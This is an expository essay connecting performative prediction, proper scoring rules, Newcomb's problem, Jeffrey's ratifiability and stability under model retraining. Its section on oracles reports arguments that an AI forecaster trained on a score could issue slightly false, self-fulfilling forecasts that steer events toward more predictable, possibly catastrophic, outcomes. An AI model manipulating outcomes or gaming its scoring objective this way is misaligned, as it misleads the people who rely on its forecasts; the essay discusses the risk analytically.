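# Ratifiable Choices and Performatively Stable AI Predictors

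## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. A poll can bring out voters who would have stayed home, and a published warning about a bank can start the run it warned of. Two fields have studied this problem. In machine learning, engineers keep retraining models on data that earlier models helped to produce, and researchers call a predictor performatively stable if retraining it on the data it caused returns the same predictor. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, philosophers call an option ratifiable if it still looks best supposing one has decided on it. The two conditions look similar, and how similar they are matters for AI systems that make forecasts, because the people who rely on these systems want them to describe events without bringing them about.

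Polls on Swiss referenda can change the results they forecast. The last national poll usually comes out eleven days before the vote, when postal ballots are already arriving, and the canton of Geneva counts those ballots day by day. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used these daily counts to study 52 federal votes. When a poll was closer by one standard deviation, turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days, with no such difference before the poll appeared. Turnout rose most in municipalities that leaned towards the trailing side, and that side's share of the vote rose there too. Close polls therefore helped the trailing side catch up, and in the researchers' simulations the effect was large enough to flip several votes on matters such as immigration and pensions. Field experiments in which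 randomly chosen voters were told how close a race was found no effect on turnout. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that voters in the comparison groups had seen the polls elsewhere.

Forecasts that state a chance of winning seem to affect voting more than projected vote shares do. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, had 1,171 people play an election game in which a vote cost $1 and the result won or lost them $2. A forecast 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9%; projected vote shares had no detectable effect. They also report that during the 2018 US midterm elections, an error in the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House at 60%. Betting odds then moved in the same direction, and US government bond yields jumped by two to four hundredths of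 a percentage point. This is a single episode, but little else was happening at that hour to explain the market movements.

### The response function

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would prompt economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast.

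Some notation shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some yes/no event, and let the response function f(p) be the true probability of the event once people have heard p. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat, because the forecast does not affect the weather. It slopes upwards for a self-fulfilling forecast and downwards for a self-defeating one. For example, suppose the favourite's supporters in an election are less likely to vote when they hear good news, so that the favourite's chance of winning is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If the forecaster announces 0.9, the true chance is 0.45, and if the forecaster announces 0.45, it is 0.675. An announcement of 0.6, however, leaves the true chance at 0.6. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, and it is accurate even after the public has reacted to it.

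Two 1954 papers showed that this result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen, provided that f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with price forecasts, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner 
illustrate the argument with a square that has the announced forecast p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. The curve f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it, so a continuous curve must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 for some p. This drawing does not work for more than two possible outcomes, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem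 gives the same conclusion.

That refutes Morgenstern's impossibility claim for continuous responses, but it does not identify which number a forecaster should announce. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to work out the right number in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public believes forecasts, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

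The response function may also fail to be continuous. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off, the function jumps at that cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a simple example: f(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 for forecasts above it. The function jumps across the line f(p) = p at 0.5, so every possible forecast is wrong by one percentage point. A forecaster can still be accurate on average by choosing between forecasts at random, with stated probabilities. If she announces 0.5 half the time and slightly more than 0.5 the other half, the two errors cancel and the average forecast equals the average frequency of the event. Perdomo proves that forecasts which match outcomes in this averaged sense exist however people respond, and that a learning procedure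 can find them efficiently from observed outcomes, which the proofs of the 1950s had left open.

There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). This function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of the three forecasts would be accurate if published, though which one the newspaper printed would matter a great deal to depositors.

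### Paying for honesty

A scoring rule is a reward that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. Write q for the true probability of the event and S(p,q) for the score that a forecaster can expect from announcing p. The rule is strictly proper if, for every q, announcing q itself earns more than announcing anything else. The quadratic score is a standard example. For a yes/no event it is

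S(p,q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)².

If the event happens, the forecaster receives 2p − p² − (1 − p)², and if it does not, 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)²; the formula averages the two with weights q and 1 − q. To see why honesty pays, subtract the score of an arbitrary report from the score of the honest one. The terms collapse into

S(q,q) − S(p,q) = 2(p − q)²,

which is positive unless p = q. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect 0.58, while one who says 0.9 or 0.5 can expect 0.50.

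The subtraction holds q fixed while p varies, which is reasonable for rain. For the bank, q is f(p) and the forecaster's expected score is S(p, f(p)), so changing the announcement changes both the size of the error and the probability of a run. The guarantee of honesty no longer applies. Even perfectly honest forecasts now differ in how well they score, because a forecast at a fixed point earns S(p,p) = p² + (1 − p)². In the bank example, this is 0.82 at both 0.1 and 0.9, but only 0.52 at 0.6. A forecaster who cared only about the score would be happy with either a likely run or an unlikely one, as long as the outcome was nearly certain.

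The result of comparing possible announcements therefore depends on what one holds fixed. Philosophers have argued over a question with much the same structure for more than fifty years.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, the things the agent can do, and states, the ways the rest of the world might be. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

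Those probabilities can depend on the choice being made. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she will have had more fun if she does not study. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Not studying is better in each state, but she is wrong to treat the states as independent of what she does. Studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

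Everyone agrees about the student, but people disagree about a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast this choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone.

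| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had performed them, so it weights each state by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, so the theory recommends taking one box.

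Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the probability x that it contains the million must be the same in both calculations. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000x, and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. The theory therefore recommends taking both, whatever x is.

The best argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who did so went home a millionaire, while nearly everyone who took both did not. Causal theorists answer that the millionaires were lucky in the options the predictor gave them. They could have had $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside, and it seems odd to act against advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give. Many causal theorists grant, as the Stanford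 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, but they still insist that taking one box is a mistake when the time comes to choose.

Evidential theory also faces an awkward case, and its dispute with causal theory remains unresolved. Suppose that smoking does no harm, and that a gene causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. Smoking is then evidence that one has the gene, so with plausible numbers evidential theory appears to recommend quitting, even though quitting would protect nobody.

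A public forecast differs from Newcomb's problem in that the announcement causes the depositors to withdraw their money, so a causal decision theorist whose only aim was a high score would take f into account like anyone else. Retraining is closer to Newcomb's problem. When engineers fit a new model, the data have already been collected, just as the million is already in the box or missing from it, and the fitting procedure treats the data as fixed. But the data came from people who were responding to the previous model, so if the new model turns out much like the old one, it is evidence about the data it was trained on.

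### Oracles

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system built to answer questions or make forecasts rather than to act. Oracles appeal on safety grounds because a system that only answers questions pursues no projects of its own, and it may still be very useful. A strictly proper score seems like the natural training objective for an oracle, and developers already use one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the standard training loss for large language models is the negative of the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule.

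An oracle's forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The researchers Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, consider a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast would come true, and something other than accuracy has to decide between them. To have the oracle choose the forecast that is better for humanity, its designers would have to give it the right values, which is the task they turned to oracles to avoid. If the oracle chooses by expected score instead, it will favour whichever future is easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes add that life is chaotic, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence.

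That is far from a bank run, and nobody has shown that a forecasting system would go so far. But Perdomo's example with the jump shows the incentive to influence the outcome. The forecasts near 0.5 that are right on average have an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible for forecasts that are right on average. Announcing 0 lowers the probability of the event to 0.01 and the expected squared error to 0.01. Because this slightly false forecast scores far better, a system trained hard enough on the score could learn to make it without anything like a wish to control events.

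Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle that picks its forecast without regard to the forecast's own effects, though they did not know how to train one reliably. Ordinary retraining is at least somewhat similar, because each round takes the data as given and picks the predictor that fits them best. If retraining converges, it produces a predictor that is still the best fit to the data that results from its own use. Ratificationists set a similar requirement for choices. They hold that rational agents choose only ratifiable options, at least when there are any, and an option is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who knows they have chosen it. This raises the question of whether stability under retraining is the same thing as ratifiability.

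## What makes a choice ratifiable

Ratifiability began as a repair to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965 in the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and he called an act's evidential expected utility its desirability. The calculation makes no use of causation, which Jeffrey saw as one of the theory's main virtues, according to James M. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*. Newcomb's problem was therefore awkward for him. The theory recommends taking only the opaque box, but Jeffrey came to think that taking both was right.

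Jeffrey's remedy, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), was to require that a choice be ratifiable. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's summary of the requirement: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

### Jeffrey's test

To test an option A, an agent first supposes that she has finally decided on A. The decision may be evidence about the world, so she revises her probabilities to take account of it. With the revised probabilities she works out how desirable it would be to do A, and how desirable it would be to do each alternative instead. A is ratifiable if no alternative comes out ahead. In symbols, let A* be the decision to do A, and let Des(B | A*) be the desirability of doing B on the supposition of that decision. Option A is ratifiable if

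Des(A | A*) ≥ Des(B | A*) for every alternative B.

The right-hand side concerns an agent who decides on one act and performs another. Jeffrey needs there to be some chance of this, however small, because his desirabilities depend on conditional probabilities. To evaluate taking one box, the agent needs the probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, which is P(million and one box) divided by P(one box). If deciding and acting were the same event, supposing a decision to take both boxes would make P(one box) zero, and the division would be undefined. Deciding and acting can differ if, for example, a stroke prevents a prisoner from confessing as he had decided to, or a secret dose of a truth drug makes him confess against his decision. A change of mind does not count, because the agent is supposing that her decision is final.

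In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz gives a separate reason for distinguishing decisions from acts. Someone thinking of travelling to Aleppo should consider that he will have to hire a horse and may never arrive. Both are relevant to deciding to go, and he would miss them if he asked only how good it would be to have gone.

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, and that slips between decision and act are independent of what is in the boxes. If the agent has decided to take one box, the opaque box holds the million with probability 0.99. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. If she has decided to take both, the probability of the million is only 0.01, so taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

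| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Supposing a decision to take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever was predicted. An agent who decided to take one box would therefore have a reason to change her decision as soon as she had made it, so only taking both is ratifiable. Taking both is also much worse news, because an agent who learns that she will do so can expect $11,000, whereas one who learns that she will take one box can expect $990,000.

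### Slips that carry information

Jeffrey hoped to reach the causal theorists' answer without causal notions. He added only the decision to his old theory, treating it as distinct from the act and prior to it. According to Joyce, the idea owed much to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Eells argued that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, so anything that makes her choice a sign of the state of the world must work through these. If she knows her own mind well enough, her act can give her no new evidence about the state.

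This is called screening off. A decision screens off the act from the state if, once the agent knows her decision, learning what she actually does doesn't change the probability of the state. The Newcomb calculation assumed this by using 0.99 for both figures in the first row. The assumption is reasonable if slips are random, but the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which they are not.

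His case is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. The prisoners think so much alike that each takes his own choice as strong evidence of the other's. Evidential theory therefore recommends silence, since a prisoner can expect one year if he stays silent and four if he confesses. Jeffrey's test normally reverses this advice. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects the other to confess too, so staying silent instead would get him ten years rather than four. A prisoner who has decided to stay silent expects the other to do the same, so confessing instead would set him free. Only confessing is ratifiable, which is the result Jeffrey wanted.

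Van Fraassen added that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess still expects the other to confess. But if he slipped and kept silent, the other would probably have slipped too, and they would serve one year each. Silence now looks better than confession even supposing he has decided to confess, so confessing is no longer ratifiable and silence is. Neither prisoner can influence the other's choice, so causal theory still recommends confessing.

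The Newcomb calculation can fail in the same way. Suppose the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions, and is right 99% of the time about which boxes the agent ends up taking, whatever she decided. If she decides to take both boxes, actually taking both is still worth $11,000, but slipping and taking only one is now worth $990,000. One-boxing is then the only ratifiable option by Jeffrey's test.

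Philosophers disagreed about how seriously to take such cases. Sobel found van Fraassen's version of the dilemma implausible because it is hard to imagine a stroke that would strike one prisoner if and only if it struck the other. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a stronger defence of evidential theory by Eells and Elliott Sober. They argue that if an agent believes her act will match the state however she deliberates, standards of rational decision do not apply to her problem. Where the correlation is weaker, they add, evidential theory goes wrong only to the extent that those standards do not apply. Armendt replies that slips can be correlated with the state and still fall far short of making the act inevitable. In that case, the agent has a real choice, and she would choose badly by following evidential theory.

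Sobel preferred a case with more natural assumptions. A woman in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, so she has decided not to go for any. She also believes that she is very suggestible, and that the screen flashes the word "popcorn", too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is some left. If she went, that would be good evidence that the word had flashed and so that there was popcorn. Given that she has decided to stay, then, going looks better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is ratifiable, because a decision to go would be strong evidence of popcorn, and an accident on the way to the lobby would not be further evidence either way. But she is nearly sure that there is none, and Sobel thinks that staying is the only sensible choice.

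Sobel reports that Jeffrey still thought ratifiability solved these problems in 1981, but had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the 1983 edition. That edition, which introduced the requirement, also contains van Fraassen's counterexample. In its preface, Jeffrey admits that the new rule gives the right solution in many but, "alas!", not all of the troublesome cases. Sobel believes that Jeffrey added this aside at the last minute. In the later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey writes that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases" and that he recast it in papers of 1988 and 1993.

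By the time of that chapter, Jeffrey had come to doubt that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. His main example is an imagined gene that causes both smoking and cancer. People with the gene continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, while for people without it the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. If a smoker thinks he has a 30% chance of having the gene, his probability of cancer is 9.3% if he continues and 2.5% if he quits. But if he learned whether he had the gene, the probability would be 20% with it or 1% without it, whatever he did. Jeffrey argues that in a genuine decision, the probabilities of outcomes given acts stay constant while the agent deliberates, and only the probabilities of the acts change. The smoker's probabilities of cancer given each act change with his opinion about his genes, so Jeffrey concludes that he is finding out what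 he is already disposed to do. Joyce rejects this argument and still regards Newcomb problems as trouble for Jeffrey's theory. He also notes that many causal theorists had found ratifiability plausible and built it into their own theories.

### The causal version

Causal theorists can define ratifiability without any slips. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, starts from a list of states K that the agent's acts cannot influence, such as the possible contents of the opaque box. Let P(K | A) be the probability of state K given that she does A, and let u(B, K) be the utility of doing B when K is the actual state. The expected utility of B, on the supposition that she does A, is

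U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K),

where the sum runs over all the states. Option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, had already proposed essentially the same definition.

The probabilities in this formula come from supposing A, and they stay fixed while the agent considers B. She never conditions on doing B, so she never divides by zero, and correlated slips make no difference. In Newcomb's problem the formula gives the four values in the table even if the predictor foresees slips. But using it requires a judgement about which features of the world the acts cannot influence, and this is the kind of causal judgement Jeffrey wanted to do without. Skyrms adds that anyone prepared to make this judgement can find the right choice more simply by maximising causal expected utility. He thinks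 the idea matters more for the study of deliberation and of games.

As Skyrms points out, U(A | A) is Jeffrey's original desirability of A. Evidential theory therefore compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), judging each option by the evidence that choosing it would provide. In the table above, it compares the $990,000 at the top left with the $11,000 at the bottom right. The test for ratifiability compares U(A | A) with U(B | A), so it compares only figures in the same row.

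An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can still have beliefs about what would happen if she took one. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalizes Jeffrey's idea and shows that a theory of such beliefs leads to the same structure more directly. Evidential and causal decision theory then agree, given suitable formal versions of each and certain restrictions on what the agent believes. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, describes a related result. Once we account for the agent updating on her own act, her confidence that a state would result from the act equals the ordinary probability of the state given the act.

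According to Skyrms, the remaining disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory concerns the acts that the agent does not choose. At the moment of action she is certain of the act she is performing, so its evidential and causal values are equal. The alternatives then have probability zero, so their evidential values are undefined, but one can ask what values they approach as she makes up her mind. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and rewards her only if the prediction is correct, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She believes the demon is never wrong. As she becomes certain she will perform the first act, the causal value of the second falls towards 0, since the demon has almost certainly not predicted it, but its evidential value stays at 2. Skyrms uses this example to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in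 which conditional probabilities change continuously can make the two theories agree from every starting point.

He also proves a more encouraging result about causal ratifiability. Suppose the agent's final choice A remains ratifiable for some time up to the moment of action, and the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously. Then A has the highest causal expected utility at that moment. If some alternative B had a higher causal expected utility then, when the agent is certain of choosing A, U(B | A) would exceed U(A | A). By continuity, U(B | A) would also have exceeded U(A | A) shortly before, so A would not have been ratifiable during that time.

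This result does not determine which option to choose when several are ratifiable, as happens with the nice demon. Whichever act the agent performs, the demon has predicted it and the other act would earn nothing, so both are ratifiable. Harper's rule is to choose, among the ratifiable options, one with the highest causal expected utility by the agent's present probabilities. If she thinks it 90% likely that the demon has predicted the first act, that act is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she should perform the first. Schwarz describes another version of the rule, which selects the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility on the supposition that she chooses it. Under this version she should perform the second act, which is worth 2 if chosen, while the first is worth 1.

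The same choice between rules arises in Sobel's cinema example. Under the causal definition, staying becomes ratifiable as well as going, because if the woman stays, there is almost certainly no popcorn and going would be a wasted trip. Under Harper's rule she then stays, since she is nearly sure at the outset that the popcorn has sold out, while under the other rule she goes to the lobby.

Not all causal theorists want a ratifiability requirement. Armendt holds that a correct choice need only maximise causal expected utility, and Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, denies that stability gives an agent reasons for or against an option.

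### Best replies and equilibrium

Game theorists had long used a similar idea for choices that involve other people. A strategy is a best reply if no other strategy would do better against what the other players are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. Harper uses a small game to show how ratifiability relates to these ideas. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

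| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The players choose independently, but Row is sure that Column will anticipate her choice and best-respond to it. If she plays top, Column will have played left, and she gets 3. If she plays bottom, Column will have played right, and she gets 2. Evidential theory therefore recommends top. But supposing that she plays top, she believes that Column is playing left, and against left she would get 10 by playing bottom, so top is not ratifiable. Supposing that she plays bottom, she expects Column to play right, and switching to top would reduce her payoff from 2 to 0. Bottom is therefore ratifiable, although, as in Newcomb's problem, choosing it is worse news for her than choosing the alternative. Bottom and right form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

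Harper explains that Row uses two kinds of hypothetical reasoning. When she supposes that she will play top, she updates her beliefs about Column. When she then considers bottom as an alternative, she holds those new beliefs fixed, because her choice has no influence on Column's. In this sense, a ratifiable act is a best reply given the evidence it provides about the world.

However, ratifiability covers only Row's side of the equilibrium. Column's side comes from Row's belief that Column will make the best reply. If she thought that Column always played left, bottom would still be ratifiable for her, but bottom and left would not be an equilibrium, since Column could get 10 instead of 1 by switching to right. Newcomb's problem fits the equilibrium pattern if one treats the predictor as a player whose only goal is to predict correctly. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor's best reply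 is to predict that she will, and her best reply to that prediction is to take both.

Skyrms found the concept, though not the name, in a 1987 argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Suppose a player knows that she will receive private information, update on it and then choose the best act available, and knows how she would break any tie. She can then be certain, before the information arrives, that her choice will be ratifiable. If she supposes that she will do A, she is supposing that she will receive one of the pieces of information that would lead her to A. A is the best act given each of those pieces, so it is also the best act given only that one of them will arrive.

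If all the players are like this and start from the same probabilities, they are in what Aumann called a correlated equilibrium. Each player does best by acting on a private signal, given what they can infer from it about the others. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green infers that the cross traffic sees red, so her best reply is to go. If the players also know from the start what they will do, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

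In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is sure that she will do something ratifiable is sure from the start that she will take both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero, so its evidential value is undefined and evidential theory cannot recommend it. Skyrms warns that being sure of choosing something ratifiable is a much stronger assumption than it looks. In some problems no option is ratifiable, so no agent could satisfy it.

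## What makes a predictor stable under retraining

A predictive model can also be a best reply to a situation it helped create. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default, and charges higher interest to those the model rates as risky. Higher interest makes default more likely, so next year's loan records partly reflect this year's model. If the bank fits a new model to those records and uses it to set interest rates, the records change again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out conditions under which this process settles on a single model.

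### Stable and optimal models

In this framework, θ stands for a model, specifically the list of numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying the model, meaning how often each kind of case occurs and with what outcome. A loss measures how badly a model does on a case, so a score with its sign reversed is a loss. The framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, and that only the choice of model shifts the data.

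Write R(φ | θ) for the average loss of a model φ on the data that θ causes. A model θ is performatively stable if

R(θ | θ) ≤ R(φ | θ) for every model φ,

and it is performatively optimal if

R(θ | θ) ≤ R(φ | φ) for every model φ.

Both left-hand sides are the loss that θ incurs once it is in use. θ is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that θ caused, and optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would cause itself. A performatively optimal model therefore never does worse in use than a stable one, but it need not be the best fit to its own data.

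Engineers can test for stability using data collected under the current model. They fit the best model they can to those data and check whether it beats the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality has no such test, because data collected under one model generally don't show how people would respond to another. They compare stable points to echo chambers. The data at a stable point give no reason to change the model, even though another model may well have a lower loss once deployed.

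### Retraining as a repeated map

Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest loss on D(θ). A model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ. Full retraining deploys some model θ₀, replaces it with θ₁ = G(θ₀), deploys that, and so on, finding the best fit to the new data each round. In practice, developers often take smaller steps by gradient descent, which can behave differently.

ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* plots retraining on a plane. The horizontal axis shows which model produced the data, and the vertical axis shows which model is being evaluated. Training moves vertically because it changes the model but not the data. Deployment then moves horizontally to the diagonal, where the two models are the same. Ordinary machine learning theory covers only a single vertical line, where the source of the data is fixed.

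Suppose a website forecasts whether crowdfunding campaigns will reach their targets. The campaigns are all alike, so it publishes the same probability p for each, and a higher forecast attracts more backers. The true chance of success is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the website publishes 0.9, 65% of the campaigns succeed. The best fit to those results under the quadratic score is 0.65, so the website publishes that next. Then only 52.5% succeed, and the engineers retrain again. The left half of the table shows this process and the score each forecast receives in use. The right half shows the same process starting from a forecast of 0.

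| Round | Forecast, starting at 0.9 | Score in use | Forecast, starting at 0 | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.5075 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

Both sequences tend to 0.4, the only fixed point of f and so the only stable forecast. But 0.4 is not the performatively optimal forecast. Putting q = 0.2 + 0.5p into the quadratic score gives

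S(p, f(p)) = 0.6 − 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 0. A forecast of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, since a fifth of the campaigns still succeed. It nevertheless scores 0.60, against 0.52 for the accurate forecast, because discouraging the backers makes the outcome easier to predict.

Retraining moves the forecast away from this optimum, even though each new forecast would have scored higher on the data the engineers had. With a forecast of 0 in use, the recorded success rate is 20% and the score is 0.60. A forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.68 on the same records, so the engineers switch to it. Backers respond, the success rate rises to 30%, and the score falls to 0.56. On the new records, a forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.58, so the engineers switch again, and the score falls to 0.54.

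The optimum need not lie at an extreme. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the true chance is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p when the forecast is p. The stable forecast is then 0.75, while the optimal one is about 0.83, which makes the true chance about 0.77. In their example, the stable and optimal models coincide only if the forecast has no effect on the coin.

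### The condition for convergence

Whether retraining is sure to converge depends on a single number,

ρ = (sensitivity × smoothness) / strong convexity.

Sensitivity measures how far the data move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues compare distributions using the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are heaps of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The sensitivity is ε if changing the model by some amount never moves the data by more than ε times that amount. For a yes/no event, the distance between two distributions is the difference between the two probabilities, so the sensitivity is the steepest slope of f, which is 0.5 in the crowdfunding example.

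Smoothness and strong convexity describe the loss. Training minimizes the average loss by finding the model at which its gradient, or slope, is zero. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the gradient can change when the data change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can change the gradient a lot. The strong convexity constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The smaller γ is, the further a given change in the gradient can move that minimum.

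For the quadratic score, let z be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The loss is 2(z − p)² − 1, and its gradient is 4(p − z). The gradient changes by 4 for each unit change in either z or p, so β and γ are both 4 and cancel, leaving ρ = 0.5. ρ likewise equals the steepest slope of the response in the class of quadratic problems that Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*.

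Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists and full retraining converges to it from any starting point. Take two models, θ and φ, a distance d apart. The data they cause are at most εd apart. G(θ) is the best fit to the data from θ, so the gradient at G(θ) is zero on those data. On the data from φ, the gradient at G(θ) is at most βεd. But the gradient on the data from φ grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from G(φ), the best fit to those data. G(θ) is therefore at most βεd/γ, which is ρd, from G(φ).

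One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, there cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one. After k rounds, the distance to it is at most ρᵏ times the initial distance. In the crowdfunding example, the distance to 0.4 halves each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that full retraining has no faster guaranteed rate under these assumptions.

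The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that, if ρ is below one half, retraining very probably ends up close to the stable model.

Full retraining can also fail if the loss lacks strong convexity, even when the model barely affects the data. Suppose that θ can be anything from −1 to 1, that the loss is zθ, and that deploying θ makes every data point z equal to 0.01θ. The only stable model is θ = 0. If the engineers start with a positive θ, the data are slightly positive and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes the data slightly negative, so the next best fit is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens because the loss is a straight line in θ, so a small change in the data that reverses its slope moves the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

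### The slope rule

For a single published probability, full retraining takes a simpler form. Any strictly proper score makes the observed frequency the best fit, so G(p) = f(p) whichever of these scores the engineers use. Close to a fixed point p*, the response function is nearly a straight line with some slope s, and

f(p) − p* ≈ s × (p − p*).

Each round therefore multiplies the error by about s. Full retraining that starts near a fixed point converges to it if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and moves away from it if the slope is below −1 or above 1.

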